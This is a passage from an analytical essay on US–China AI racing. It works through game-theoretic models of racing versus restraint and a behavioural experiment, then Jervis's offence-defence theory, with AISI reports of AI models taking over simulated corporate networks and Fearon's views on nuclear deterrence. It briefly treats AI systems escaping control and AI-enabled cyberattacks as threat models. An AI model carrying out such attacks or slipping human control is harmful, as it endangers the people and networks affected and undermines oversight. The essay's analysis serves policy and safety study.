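| Racing pays whatever the rival does | Set the rules and penalties, but leave the temptation | Essential, because punishment has to follow quickly | Helps if it prevents a cheat from winning outright |
| Distrust | Help if evidence backs them up | Helps even without penalties, by showing that the rival is holding back | Seldom needed |
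| Relative gains | Must settle who gains how much | May reveal a gap and harden positions | Can even out a lopsided deal, unless only the gap matters |
| Fear of being overtaken | Cannot bind the future winner | Gives warning, but does not stop the winner from demanding new terms | The main remedy, if it keeps power from shifting |
| Pressure at home | Have to satisfy those who can block a deal | Gives leaders evidence to show their critics | Often hard to sell |

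Fearon pointed out that a rising state may want to share power to avoid an attack, although power-sharing sounds the least realistic of the three because the state must give up part of its advantage. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. A modern equivalent might give both countries access to the most capable models, or put the largest data centres under joint control so that neither could use them alone.

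A concession can make a rival more powerful, however. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Handing over advanced chips raises the same problem. Fearon thought the problem should arise only if even the smallest possible transfer sharply changes the balance of power. A government could therefore deliver chips in small batches and stop if the other side broke its word.

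Sharing chips may also make cheating more tempting. With more chips, China would have less reason to fear being overtaken, but a better chance of winning if it raced in secret. Washington would therefore want monitoring in place before it delivered any chips.

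## How the danger of the technology changes the incentive to race

In most arms races the danger falls mainly on the loser. But if the winner of an AI race may lose control of its system, winning is dangerous too, and both rivals have to weigh that danger against the benefits of winning. Researchers who have modelled this choice mathematically disagree about whether the danger gives rivals enough reason to stop. Much of the disagreement comes from whether they assume that a country holding back alone makes disaster less likely or only lets its rival win.

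### Safety as a loss of speed

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a 2013 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each decides how careful to be, but care slows it down, and a careless winner may cause a disaster for everyone. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information can increase it too, because teams that know more about each other take less care.

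A two-team version shows why. Each team has a random capability score between 0 and 1 and chooses a safety level s, also between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety. The faster team wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 and the teams are such bitter enemies that losing is as bad as a disaster, with both worth 0. If neither team knows either score, each does best to choose s = 0.5 when the other does the same, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

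If both scores are public and the leader is ahead by 0.1, it can set its safety level no higher than 0.1, because at any higher level the other team could cut its own safety and overtake. The chance of disaster is then 90 per cent. With a lead of 0.8, the leader could set its level at 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20 per cent. Two random scores differ by a third on average, so publishing them raises the average chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. Enmity matters because it determines how hard the team behind will compete. If losing safely were worth half as much as winning, a leader ahead by 0.1 could double its safety level to 0.2 without being overtaken.

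Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied states racing for a dangerous military technology and found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In the two-team example, any lead guarantees victory, so the example probably exaggerates the harm done by information about rivals.

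### When disaster outweighs winning

These models explain how careful a racer will be, but they assume that there is a race. A simpler game shows when a country would rather not race. Suppose that each country gains W if it wins, loses L if the other country wins, and loses D if there is a disaster. If neither country builds the system, both get 0. If at least one does, the probability of disaster is p. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

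A country that races alone expects (1 − p)W − pD. That is worse than joint restraint if

p > W/(W + D).

If a disaster (D) would be as bad as winning (W) is good, the threshold is 50 per cent. It falls to 20 per cent if D is four times W, 10 per cent if it is nine times W, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times W. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold, provided that losing is at least as bad as winning is good, and a stag hunt above it. A risk of 10 per cent can therefore be enough to make joint restraint stable, even for two governments that care only about themselves.

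The cost of losing, L, does not appear in the formula, so fear of domination by the rival can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the greater that fear, the more a country needs to trust its rival before holding back makes sense. If the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, D is nine times W, and losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it thinks the rival is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. If losing is five times as bad as that, the threshold rises to 71 per cent.

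A country that is sure its rival will race should still race. In the first of these cases, racing too is worth −1.8W to it, while holding back alone is worth −2.6W, because the rival may cause the disaster anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar situation for AI companies, the "suicide region", where competition forces them to invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. The paper concludes that racing is then the only rational strategy, but in the simple game this is true only for a player that expects its rival to race.

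The same paper points out that each player counts only its own loss, although their combined loss from a disaster is 2D. If a government also counted its rival's loss, the 10 per cent threshold would fall to about 5 per cent. The paper suggests that well-designed legal liability could deter companies.

Everything so far assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Suppose instead that the risk is 12 per cent with one racer and 25 per cent with two, that D is still nine times W, and that losing is as bad as winning is good. A country then does better to hold back even if its rival races. If the risks are 8 and 20 per cent, the game is chicken, since each country would like to race alone but would rather hold back than race together. A second racer might add that much danger if it made both developers hurry, or if the loser's system could still escape control after the winner had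 finished. Someone who expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage has less reason to worry about the loser's system, because the winner could shut the project down.

### If somebody builds it anyway

In the simple game, joint restraint means that nobody builds the system. In the RAND model, exactly one country always develops AGI, and restraint only means developing it at a slower and safer pace. G is again the difference between the two prizes, x the chance that a country holding back alone gets there first, and c the shared harm from haste. Let M be the average of the two prizes and k = (0.5 − x)G, which is what a country expects to gain by racing alone, before counting the harm. Country A's payoffs are then:

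| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | M | M − k − c |
| **A races** | M + k − c | M − c |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once c, the harm from haste, exceeds k. If G, the difference between the prizes, is 100 and x is 0.3, then k is 20, so restraint can be stable only if the harm from haste is more than a fifth of the difference between the prizes.

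With these payoffs, a country in the stag hunt should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is at least k/c. This threshold is 80 per cent if the harm is 25, 50 per cent if it is 40, and 20 per cent if it is 100. Greater danger lowers the threshold but never to zero, because one country racing is enough to cause the full harm.

Abraham and colleagues list several complications that could change the result. Haste might cause small accidents and a public backlash that would slow the racer down. One country might be better at pushing the risks onto someone else. The prize and the danger might rise together if the most powerful systems were also the hardest to control.

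The rivals in Root's model sabotage each other, although mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Repeated play and "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI breakthroughs both make the competition worse. The result for repeated play is less hopeful than that of Axelrod's tournaments. In the model, shared dangers that accumulate over time could make cooperation possible. For example, a 2 per cent chance of disaster in each year of racing adds up to more than 10 per cent by the sixth year. But a government that decides one year at a time may never think the risk is large enough to stop racing.

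### A pause that still has a winner

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race that a careful country can win even if its rival rushes. The paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Two of its seven authors hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

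In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of disaster, but there is no such risk if the winner paused. A win without disaster is worth 1 and, in the harshest version, a loss without disaster is worth 0. The states are equally capable, so each has a 50 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. When technological uncertainty is fairly low (0.1 on the paper's scale), racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning to 82 per cent and leaves the rival with 18 per cent.

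The result depends on D, the cost of a disaster measured in safe wins. Working through the formulas for three values of D gives these payoffs:

| Cost of disaster (D) | Race alone (T) | Joint pause (R) | Joint race (P) | Pause alone (S) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

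The incentive first changes when D reaches about 1.59, and changes again at about 8.86. Between those values, whether a country should pause depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. When D is 4, for example, it should pause if it thinks that likelihood is at least 31 per cent. Above 8.86, it should pause even if the rival is certain to race, because a country that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins there is no disaster. In the RAND model, a country should never pause if its rival is certain to race.

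Sharing the winner's gains would make restraint easier. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the two thresholds would fall to 0.81 and 5.91. Greater uncertainty about the race would also make restraint easier. If the paper's measure of uncertainty doubled, the thresholds would be 0.76 and 2.16, because a burst of speed would be less likely to decide the outcome.

An unequal race is more complicated, because the country that is behind has less to gain from a pause. The same formulas give these results when one country leads:

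| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race if D is below | In between | Both pause if D is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 1.59 | Depends on trust | 8.86 |
| 73% | 2.79 | Depends on trust | 4.31 |
| 88% | 1.35 | Leader pauses, laggard races | 3.56 |

Roussel and colleagues say that the temptation to cut corners peaks when the two competitors are level. That is true in the sense that the danger needed to make both pause without any trust is then greatest. But a moderate lead widens the range in which both are certain to race, from 1.59 to 2.79, because the laggard is harder to persuade to pause. With a large lead, the danger may be enough to make the leader pause while the laggard races, which they call "Subversion". In the last row of the table, racing would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

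*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is more reassuring about laggards when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. In either case, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

The biggest difficulty with Roussel and colleagues' conclusion is their definition of a pause, under which one country still builds superintelligence safely and wins. Each country therefore expects to get half the prize by pausing, which makes the moratorium much more attractive than one that stopped the technology. If a pause instead meant that nobody built superintelligence, and a country that broke the pause was certain to finish first, that country would expect 0.85 − 0.15D from racing alone. If leaders thought a world without superintelligence was halfway between winning and losing safely, D would have to exceed 2.33,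 instead of 1.59, before they would keep to a joint pause. If they thought it no better than losing safely, D would have to exceed 5.67. The model describes two countries agreeing to compete carefully, and its results support that kind of agreement better than they support a ban.

### An experiment on falling behind

Few researchers have tested how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two shared the points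 if they were level.

Unsafe development also earned more points in every round. A player earned 2.4 points by being unsafe while the other was safe, 2 if both were unsafe, 1 if both were safe, and 0.6 by being safe alone. On those points alone, the game was a deadlock. The reason to be safe was the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

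Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They found no significant difference in unsafe choices between the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and players' general willingness to take risks did not predict how they behaved. The design may explain part of the first result. In a race of the expected nine rounds, a player in the 90 per cent group who made one unsafe choice ran a risk of only 10 per cent, and that choice was enough to beat a rival who always played safe.

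The finding in the title comes from an unplanned analysis. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. For players who were level and had just played safe, the odds were roughly 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had played safe in the previous round, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. For players who had just been unsafe while their rival was safe, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction.

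The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness than that they panic when they fall behind. It also gives little evidence about shared disasters, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. A person who is careful to avoid losing 100 points may be more or less careful when the rival could lose everything too.

In a computer simulation of the same game, Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies. With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, players who were always unsafe did best. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the rival. At 90 per cent, it was tit for tat, which starts safe and then copies the rival. Greater danger favoured care in the simulation, but mostly care that depended on what the rival did.

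### Keeping pace with safety research

Amodei's call for a slower pace prompted the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh to ask when competing companies would slow down voluntarily. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no risk until the more advanced company goes beyond what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

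For example, suppose that developing at full speed raises a company's own profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. Suppose too that the risk beyond the safe point is the same however far the companies go. There are then three possibilities:

- If the risk of disaster is below 5 per cent a year, the companies race. By racing together they increase their profit growth by 5 percentage points a year, which is worth more to them than the safety they give up.
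- Between 5 and 10 per cent, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- Above 10 per cent, keeping pace is stable, and racing regardless of the situation is not.

If safety research advanced at 80 per cent of full speed, the two cut-offs would fall to 2 and 4 per cent. Spending on safety research can therefore make restraint easier as well as making the systems safer, because the companies give up less by waiting for the research.

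In this model, the danger depends only on the most advanced system, so a leader can reduce it by stopping while its rival is still behind. In the cooperative outcome, the leader waits for its rival to catch up, and then the two advance together. By contrast, the plans of Amodei's 2024 essay and of Aschenbrenner both relied on keeping a lead. But the leader will wait only if safety research is not too far behind. If it is, waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger, so the leader keeps racing. If the companies put off an agreement for too long, both may stop wanting it.

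Fudenberg and Koh also consider a company that can race without provoking a response while it keeps its newest model secret. Long delays in revealing models therefore make restraint harder to sustain when the risk is in the middle range. In the example with 5 and 10 per cent cut-offs, suppose companies discount future profits at 15 per cent a year. Restraint then fails at a risk of 5.5 per cent a year if models stay hidden for more than about a year, while at 7 per cent restraint can continue even with a delay of more than four years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten the delay.

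This doesn't necessarily contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, because the information serves a different purpose. In their model, teams learn who is ahead and then choose once how careful to be, so learning that a rival is close makes them careless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies learn whether the rival is still keeping to the agreed pace and can respond if it isn't. If evaluators reported only whether a company had exceeded the limit, companies might keep most of the ability to respond with less of the danger that they become careless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds that checks on research slow the race during development but make it less stable at the end, when one side might break out.

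Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their model fits that case only loosely, because neither company in it can win outright. A bigger lead brings more profit, but the rival can always respond. A government that expected the first superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage would have more to gain from a short burst of racing.

### What each side believes about the danger

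The thresholds in all these models depend on quantities that nobody can measure, so in practice they depend on what leaders believe. Even experts' estimates fall on both sides of them. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If D is nine times W, 10 per cent is the point at which the simple game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt.

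Roussel and colleagues think concern is rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. These show that more people consider the danger worth discussing, but not that leaders think it outweighs the benefits of winning. The American officials who answered Amodei in September 2026 talked about keeping ahead of China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. An official who accepted that risk might think a disaster would be less than nine times as bad as winning is good, or might expect the rival to race anyway.

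The two governments may also disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Katzke and Futerman's argument in *The Manhattan Trap* depends on both seeing the danger. Abraham and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, as do Roussel and colleagues. In the simple game, suppose Washington puts the risk of disaster at 20 per cent and Beijing at 5 per cent, and both consider a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good. Beijing would then race even if it were sure Washington would hold back. Washington, if it knew this, would race too, despite its higher estimate of the risk.

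In Roussel and colleagues' model, the more worried country may pause while the other races. Suppose that, of two equal rivals, the first considers a disaster 10 times as bad as a safe win is good, and the second considers it only as bad as a safe win is good. The first pauses and the second races. The second has an 82 per cent chance of winning, so both face a 12 per cent chance of disaster. If new evidence persuaded the second country that a disaster would be more than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good, it would pause too.

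## Whether AI favours attack and hides intentions

Two governments that fear losing control of AI may each also fear what the other could do with it. How much they have to fear from each other depends partly on the technology. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for defence look just like preparations for attack.

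### Jervis's four worlds

The offence-defence balance affects arms races and crises in different ways. The course of an arms race depends on how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. Suppose A buys $100 million of tanks and B can restore its own safety for half as much. B spends $50 million, and if that alarms A, A spends another $25 million. The steps keep shrinking, and their combined spending never exceeds $200 million. But if each response must be 50% larger than the last, spending goes from $100 million to $150 million to $225 million and keeps growing without limit. The course of a crisis depends on whether the side that strikes first gains an advantage, which was also Schelling's concern about vulnerable missiles.

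Jervis's other variable is whether a rival can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If it can, peaceful states can recognise each other, get some warning of an attack, and agree to ban the weapons most useful for attacking.

His clearest example was the missile submarine of the 1970s. Its missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were no use for hunting other submarines. A state that built missile submarines but no force for finding its rival's could retaliate but could not disarm the rival, and the rival could see this. Land-based missiles could do both, so a rival could learn little about a state's plans from seeing it build a large force of them.

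The two variables together give four possible worlds, each with a nuclear example from Jervis:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: vulnerable land-based missiles that carry several warheads each and aim at each other | A milder dilemma: single-warhead missiles in silos so strong that destroying one takes more than one attacking missile |
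| **Preparations look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible: missile submarines, if anti-submarine weapons worked very well | Doubly stable: missile submarines that nobody can find |

Jervis treated secure retaliation as equivalent to a strong defence, since neither superpower could gain by starting a nuclear attack even though the other couldn't block it. He thought most of history resembled the top right of the table, because fortifications gave the defender an advantage but the armies behind them could also attack.

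### Evidence from cyberattacks

Researchers have tested AI's effect on attack most thoroughly in computer security. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures whether models can break into simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one such test, The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimated that this would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

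A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by so much that AISI's longest tasks could barely measure their abilities.

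The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways, because the network was small and poorly protected, nobody was defending it, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which it expected to defeat every model released in 2026. The range has separate corporate, management and research domains, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. AISI did not plant a way in. The attacker had to obtain the credentials of the research domain's main administrator account.

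AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

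The result has several limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against carrying out cyberattacks. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, though they had no passwords. A Windows feature that protects credentials was off, and no security team was watching. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

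All of these tests measure skill at attacking, and none of them measures the balance, because nobody was using AI to defend the network.

### Whether defenders can patch first

A model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. Anthropic cited the thousands of vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found as evidence of this skill. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports the company's claim that the model is exceptionally good at spotting bugs that people had overlooked. If defenders get such a model first, they can fix the flaws before attackers have anything comparable, and one fix to a widely used program protects everyone who installs the fix. AISI used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems and made the systems more resilient as a result. Methods that took more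 human effort gave more useful findings.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by September 2026 software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. For a while this seemed to favour defenders, but the article was about a warning from Dave Chismon, another NCSC official, that attackers could use AI more freely. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can usually try again, while a defender whose AI shuts down the wrong server has caused the outage it was supposed to prevent.

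By November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses with tools that could do nothing an ordinary attacker couldn't, but the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. This suggests defenders mainly struggle to install fixes in time, a problem that better models for finding flaws won't solve. The British prime minister said AI appeared to have enabled an attack on the country's welfare department that month, but investigators had not finished.

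An attacker may need only one way in, so defenders have to be very thorough. If a network has 20 possible entry points and its owner closes each with 95 per cent reliability, the chance that all of them are closed is 36 per cent. With 99 per cent reliability, that chance rises to 82 per cent. A modest improvement in maintenance, which AI may eventually provide, could therefore help defenders considerably.

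Faster patching with AI could help defenders in the long run but still make a crisis more dangerous. A government that knows of a secret flaw in its rival's systems also knows that the rival's AI may soon find and repair it, so it has a reason to exploit the flaw early. This is the kind of first-strike incentive that Jervis feared.

### How long a lead lasts

Cyberattacks can do great damage, but they don't by themselves let one great power dominate another. A lead in AI can become a decisive advantage only if it lasts long enough to turn into military power that works against a nuclear-armed rival.

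Recent leads have been short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared the cyber capabilities of leading models that anyone can download with those of models that companies keep on their own servers. It estimated that the two downloadable models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

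GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short tasks and one almost seven months older on The Last Ones, a longer test. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the longer test, but a full run cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for the closed models. These figures cover only cyber skills, and AISI cautioned that they don't show whether downloadable models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April.

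Secrecy may not lengthen a lead by much. Hatz describes a historical study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. Rival teams would then stay close behind, and the leader would have little time for safety research.

A lead of a few months can still matter if capability comes in jumps. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra solved it every time it completed a run. A country with only the older model could not have done something its rival could do reliably. The value of such a lead depends on what the leader can achieve before its rival catches up.

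### From capability to military power

Fearon took up that question in one of the five papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), which RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He gives the example of an AI that works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. Someone still has to build the factories, settle thousands of production details, and then reorganise armed forces to use the drones. The people involved want different things and don't share everything they know. A better design doesn't remove these delays. Mazarr doubts that military gains will come quickly for similar reasons.

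Cyberattack is the obvious exception, since an attacker can copy software in seconds. A country with a six-month lead in AI could use that lead for cyberattacks well before it could use it to build drones.

Fearon's main argument is that economic growth from AGI, however large, would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Before 1945, a country's size and wealth largely determined whether it could defend itself. But North Korea, with about 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue may win even if its army is weaker.

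A state could escape this only if AGI gave it either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment, using a plan that nobody could test in advance. If the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the probability that none survives is only 13 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives.

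A country with a missile shield would still have to stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon suggests that if smugglers can bring large quantities of drugs into a country, a threatened government might bring in small nuclear devices. It could also disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and use decoys or choose its plans at random so that no amount of intelligence could predict them.

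He admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or extort the people who control the weapons. He also accepts that AGI might weaken the retaliatory forces countries have today, and that an arms race to restore them would bring its own dangers. But he claims that a government facing this threat would have many ways to respond. This is convincing for a government that sees the danger coming, but less so for one that has only a few months to rebuild its forces.

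If Fearon is right, the case for racing is much weaker, because Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would also lose much of its purpose, since a country that can still retaliate has less reason to bomb a data centre. But the danger of losing control of AI would remain. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons and spread distrust within societies. He thinks the United States and China could share an interest in preventing small groups from making such weapons, though the technology's many legitimate uses would make this very difficult.

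### The same models for commerce and war

Jervis noticed that when a state built railways or other transport in a disputed region, its neighbours worried more if the route had no commercial value, because the state could then only want it for war. By this test, a new data centre reveals very little about a government's intentions, because it may serve office workers, drug companies and an army, and a government that wanted only prosperity would build it anyway.

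The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that models increasingly gain skill at cyberattack as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A company trying to build a better programming assistant may therefore also make it better at hacking, and foreign rivals can't tell from the result whether the company's intent was hostile.

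In another of the RAND and Perry World House papers, Vaynman and Volpe argue that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because telling the two uses apart would require looking deep into a rival's military and economic secrets. They propose deliberately making military AI look different. According to the introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, a cartel of leading states and companies would agree on standards such as watermarks or separate hardware for military systems. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of profitable markets. The standards could help governments that want others to recognise their defensive systems. But a government planning a surprise attack would leave the mark off, so the scheme works only if others can find unmarked military systems.

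Diplomats had a similar argument at the disarmament conferences between the world wars. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga joked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some weapons were clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even if nobody could draw a precise line between the two. In AI, the clear cases may lie in how governments use their models.

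Suppose an intelligence agency uses AI to find a thousand flaws in software that the whole world relies on. Reporting them to the software's makers would make its own country safer, but the agency would lose the chance to exploit them. Reporting is therefore a costly signal in Kydd's sense, because a government that plans to attack gives up more by it than one that doesn't. But a rival can't tell how many flaws the agency has kept secret. Releasing a powerful model for anyone to download has the same weakness, since the developer may have a better one that it hasn't released.

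A state could easily promise in its military doctrine never to use AI against a rival's nuclear command system. The promise would be more credible if the armed forces organised their units, exercises and purchases around it, because these take years to change. Even then, a cyber unit that trains to find intruders in its own networks learns much of what it would need to break into a rival's.

A government's work on controlling AI reveals little about whether it is hostile, because a government that wants to use AI as a weapon also wants to control it. The work may reassure a rival about accidents but not about an attack. Sharing it would reveal more, but may require a high degree of trust. Hatz cites a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China required such trust for the more complex technologies, because close technical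 cooperation risked exposing each side's sensitive information. The rivals that most need reassurance trust each other least, so they are the least likely to share their work.

Of these, deployment probably reveals the most, though a rival often sees it late and only in part. AI as a whole therefore belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive preparations look alike. Its column depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, which varies with the target. Because of secure nuclear forces, a state would still lose more than it gained by invading a great power's homeland, while attackers currently seem to have the advantage against poorly maintained computer networks.

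### When nobody can measure the balance

Even this placement faces the objection that nobody can measure the offence-defence balance reliably. Jervis wrote that there is no simple way to tell which side has the advantage. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, analysts first concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the superiority of defence, but closer study left him unable to make a firm judgment. Those analysts could examine a real war, whereas the evidence on AI consists of tests on simulated networks without defenders, a few months of reports about real attacks, and arguments about systems that don't exist yet. The balance also depends on what a state wants to do, since AI might make it easier to disrupt a country's hospitals without making it easier to occupy its capital.

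The usual reply is that leaders act on the balance between attack and defence as they perceive it. Before 1914 most European decision-makers thought that attack had a large advantage and that the next war would be short and cheap. They armed heavily, sought permanent allies and felt strong pressure to strike first in a crisis. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong on every point. In Jervis's view, if both sides had understood their existing weapons, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

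Mueller makes the same point about AGI in his paper for the RAND and Perry World House collection. A first strike that disarms a nuclear rival may be impossible, but a government might still attack if it fears its rival is about to become capable of one. Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence could therefore be right, and a war could still start because leaders don't believe it.

Two other contributors disagree about what would correct such beliefs. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess at each other's progress. A faster, more open race might therefore be safer, because it would give them a shared understanding of the risks. Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, answers that speed is also dangerous because developers in a hurry neglect safety and security. The collection's editors don't settle the disagreement,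 but think it may depend partly on whether competitive pressure makes rivals less open with each other. If it does, a faster race could leave governments just as uncertain, with less time to learn the truth.

The reply about beliefs saves the theory but makes it harder to apply. If perceptions drive behaviour, we can't predict what governments will do by measuring the technology, and have to find out what their leaders think. But governments can also influence each other's perceptions. Jervis thought that Washington could discourage the Soviet Union from trying a limited nuclear strike by explaining, patiently and consistently, that any nuclear war would get out of control. American and Chinese officials could likewise tell each other that they don't expect AI to disarm a nuclear power, if they believe it.

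However, persuading leaders that defence is strong can be dangerous. In September 1939, Britain and France might have been able to attack Germany successfully while much of its army was in Poland, but they were so confident in defence that they never seriously considered it. The following year, German tanks broke through the French lines.

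## What the United States and China want and how each reacts to the other

Confidence in defence did so much harm in 1939 because Germany meant to attack. If Germany had wanted only to be safe, the same confidence might have helped keep the peace. Whether reassurance would work between Washington and Beijing likewise depends on what each wants.

### A strict test

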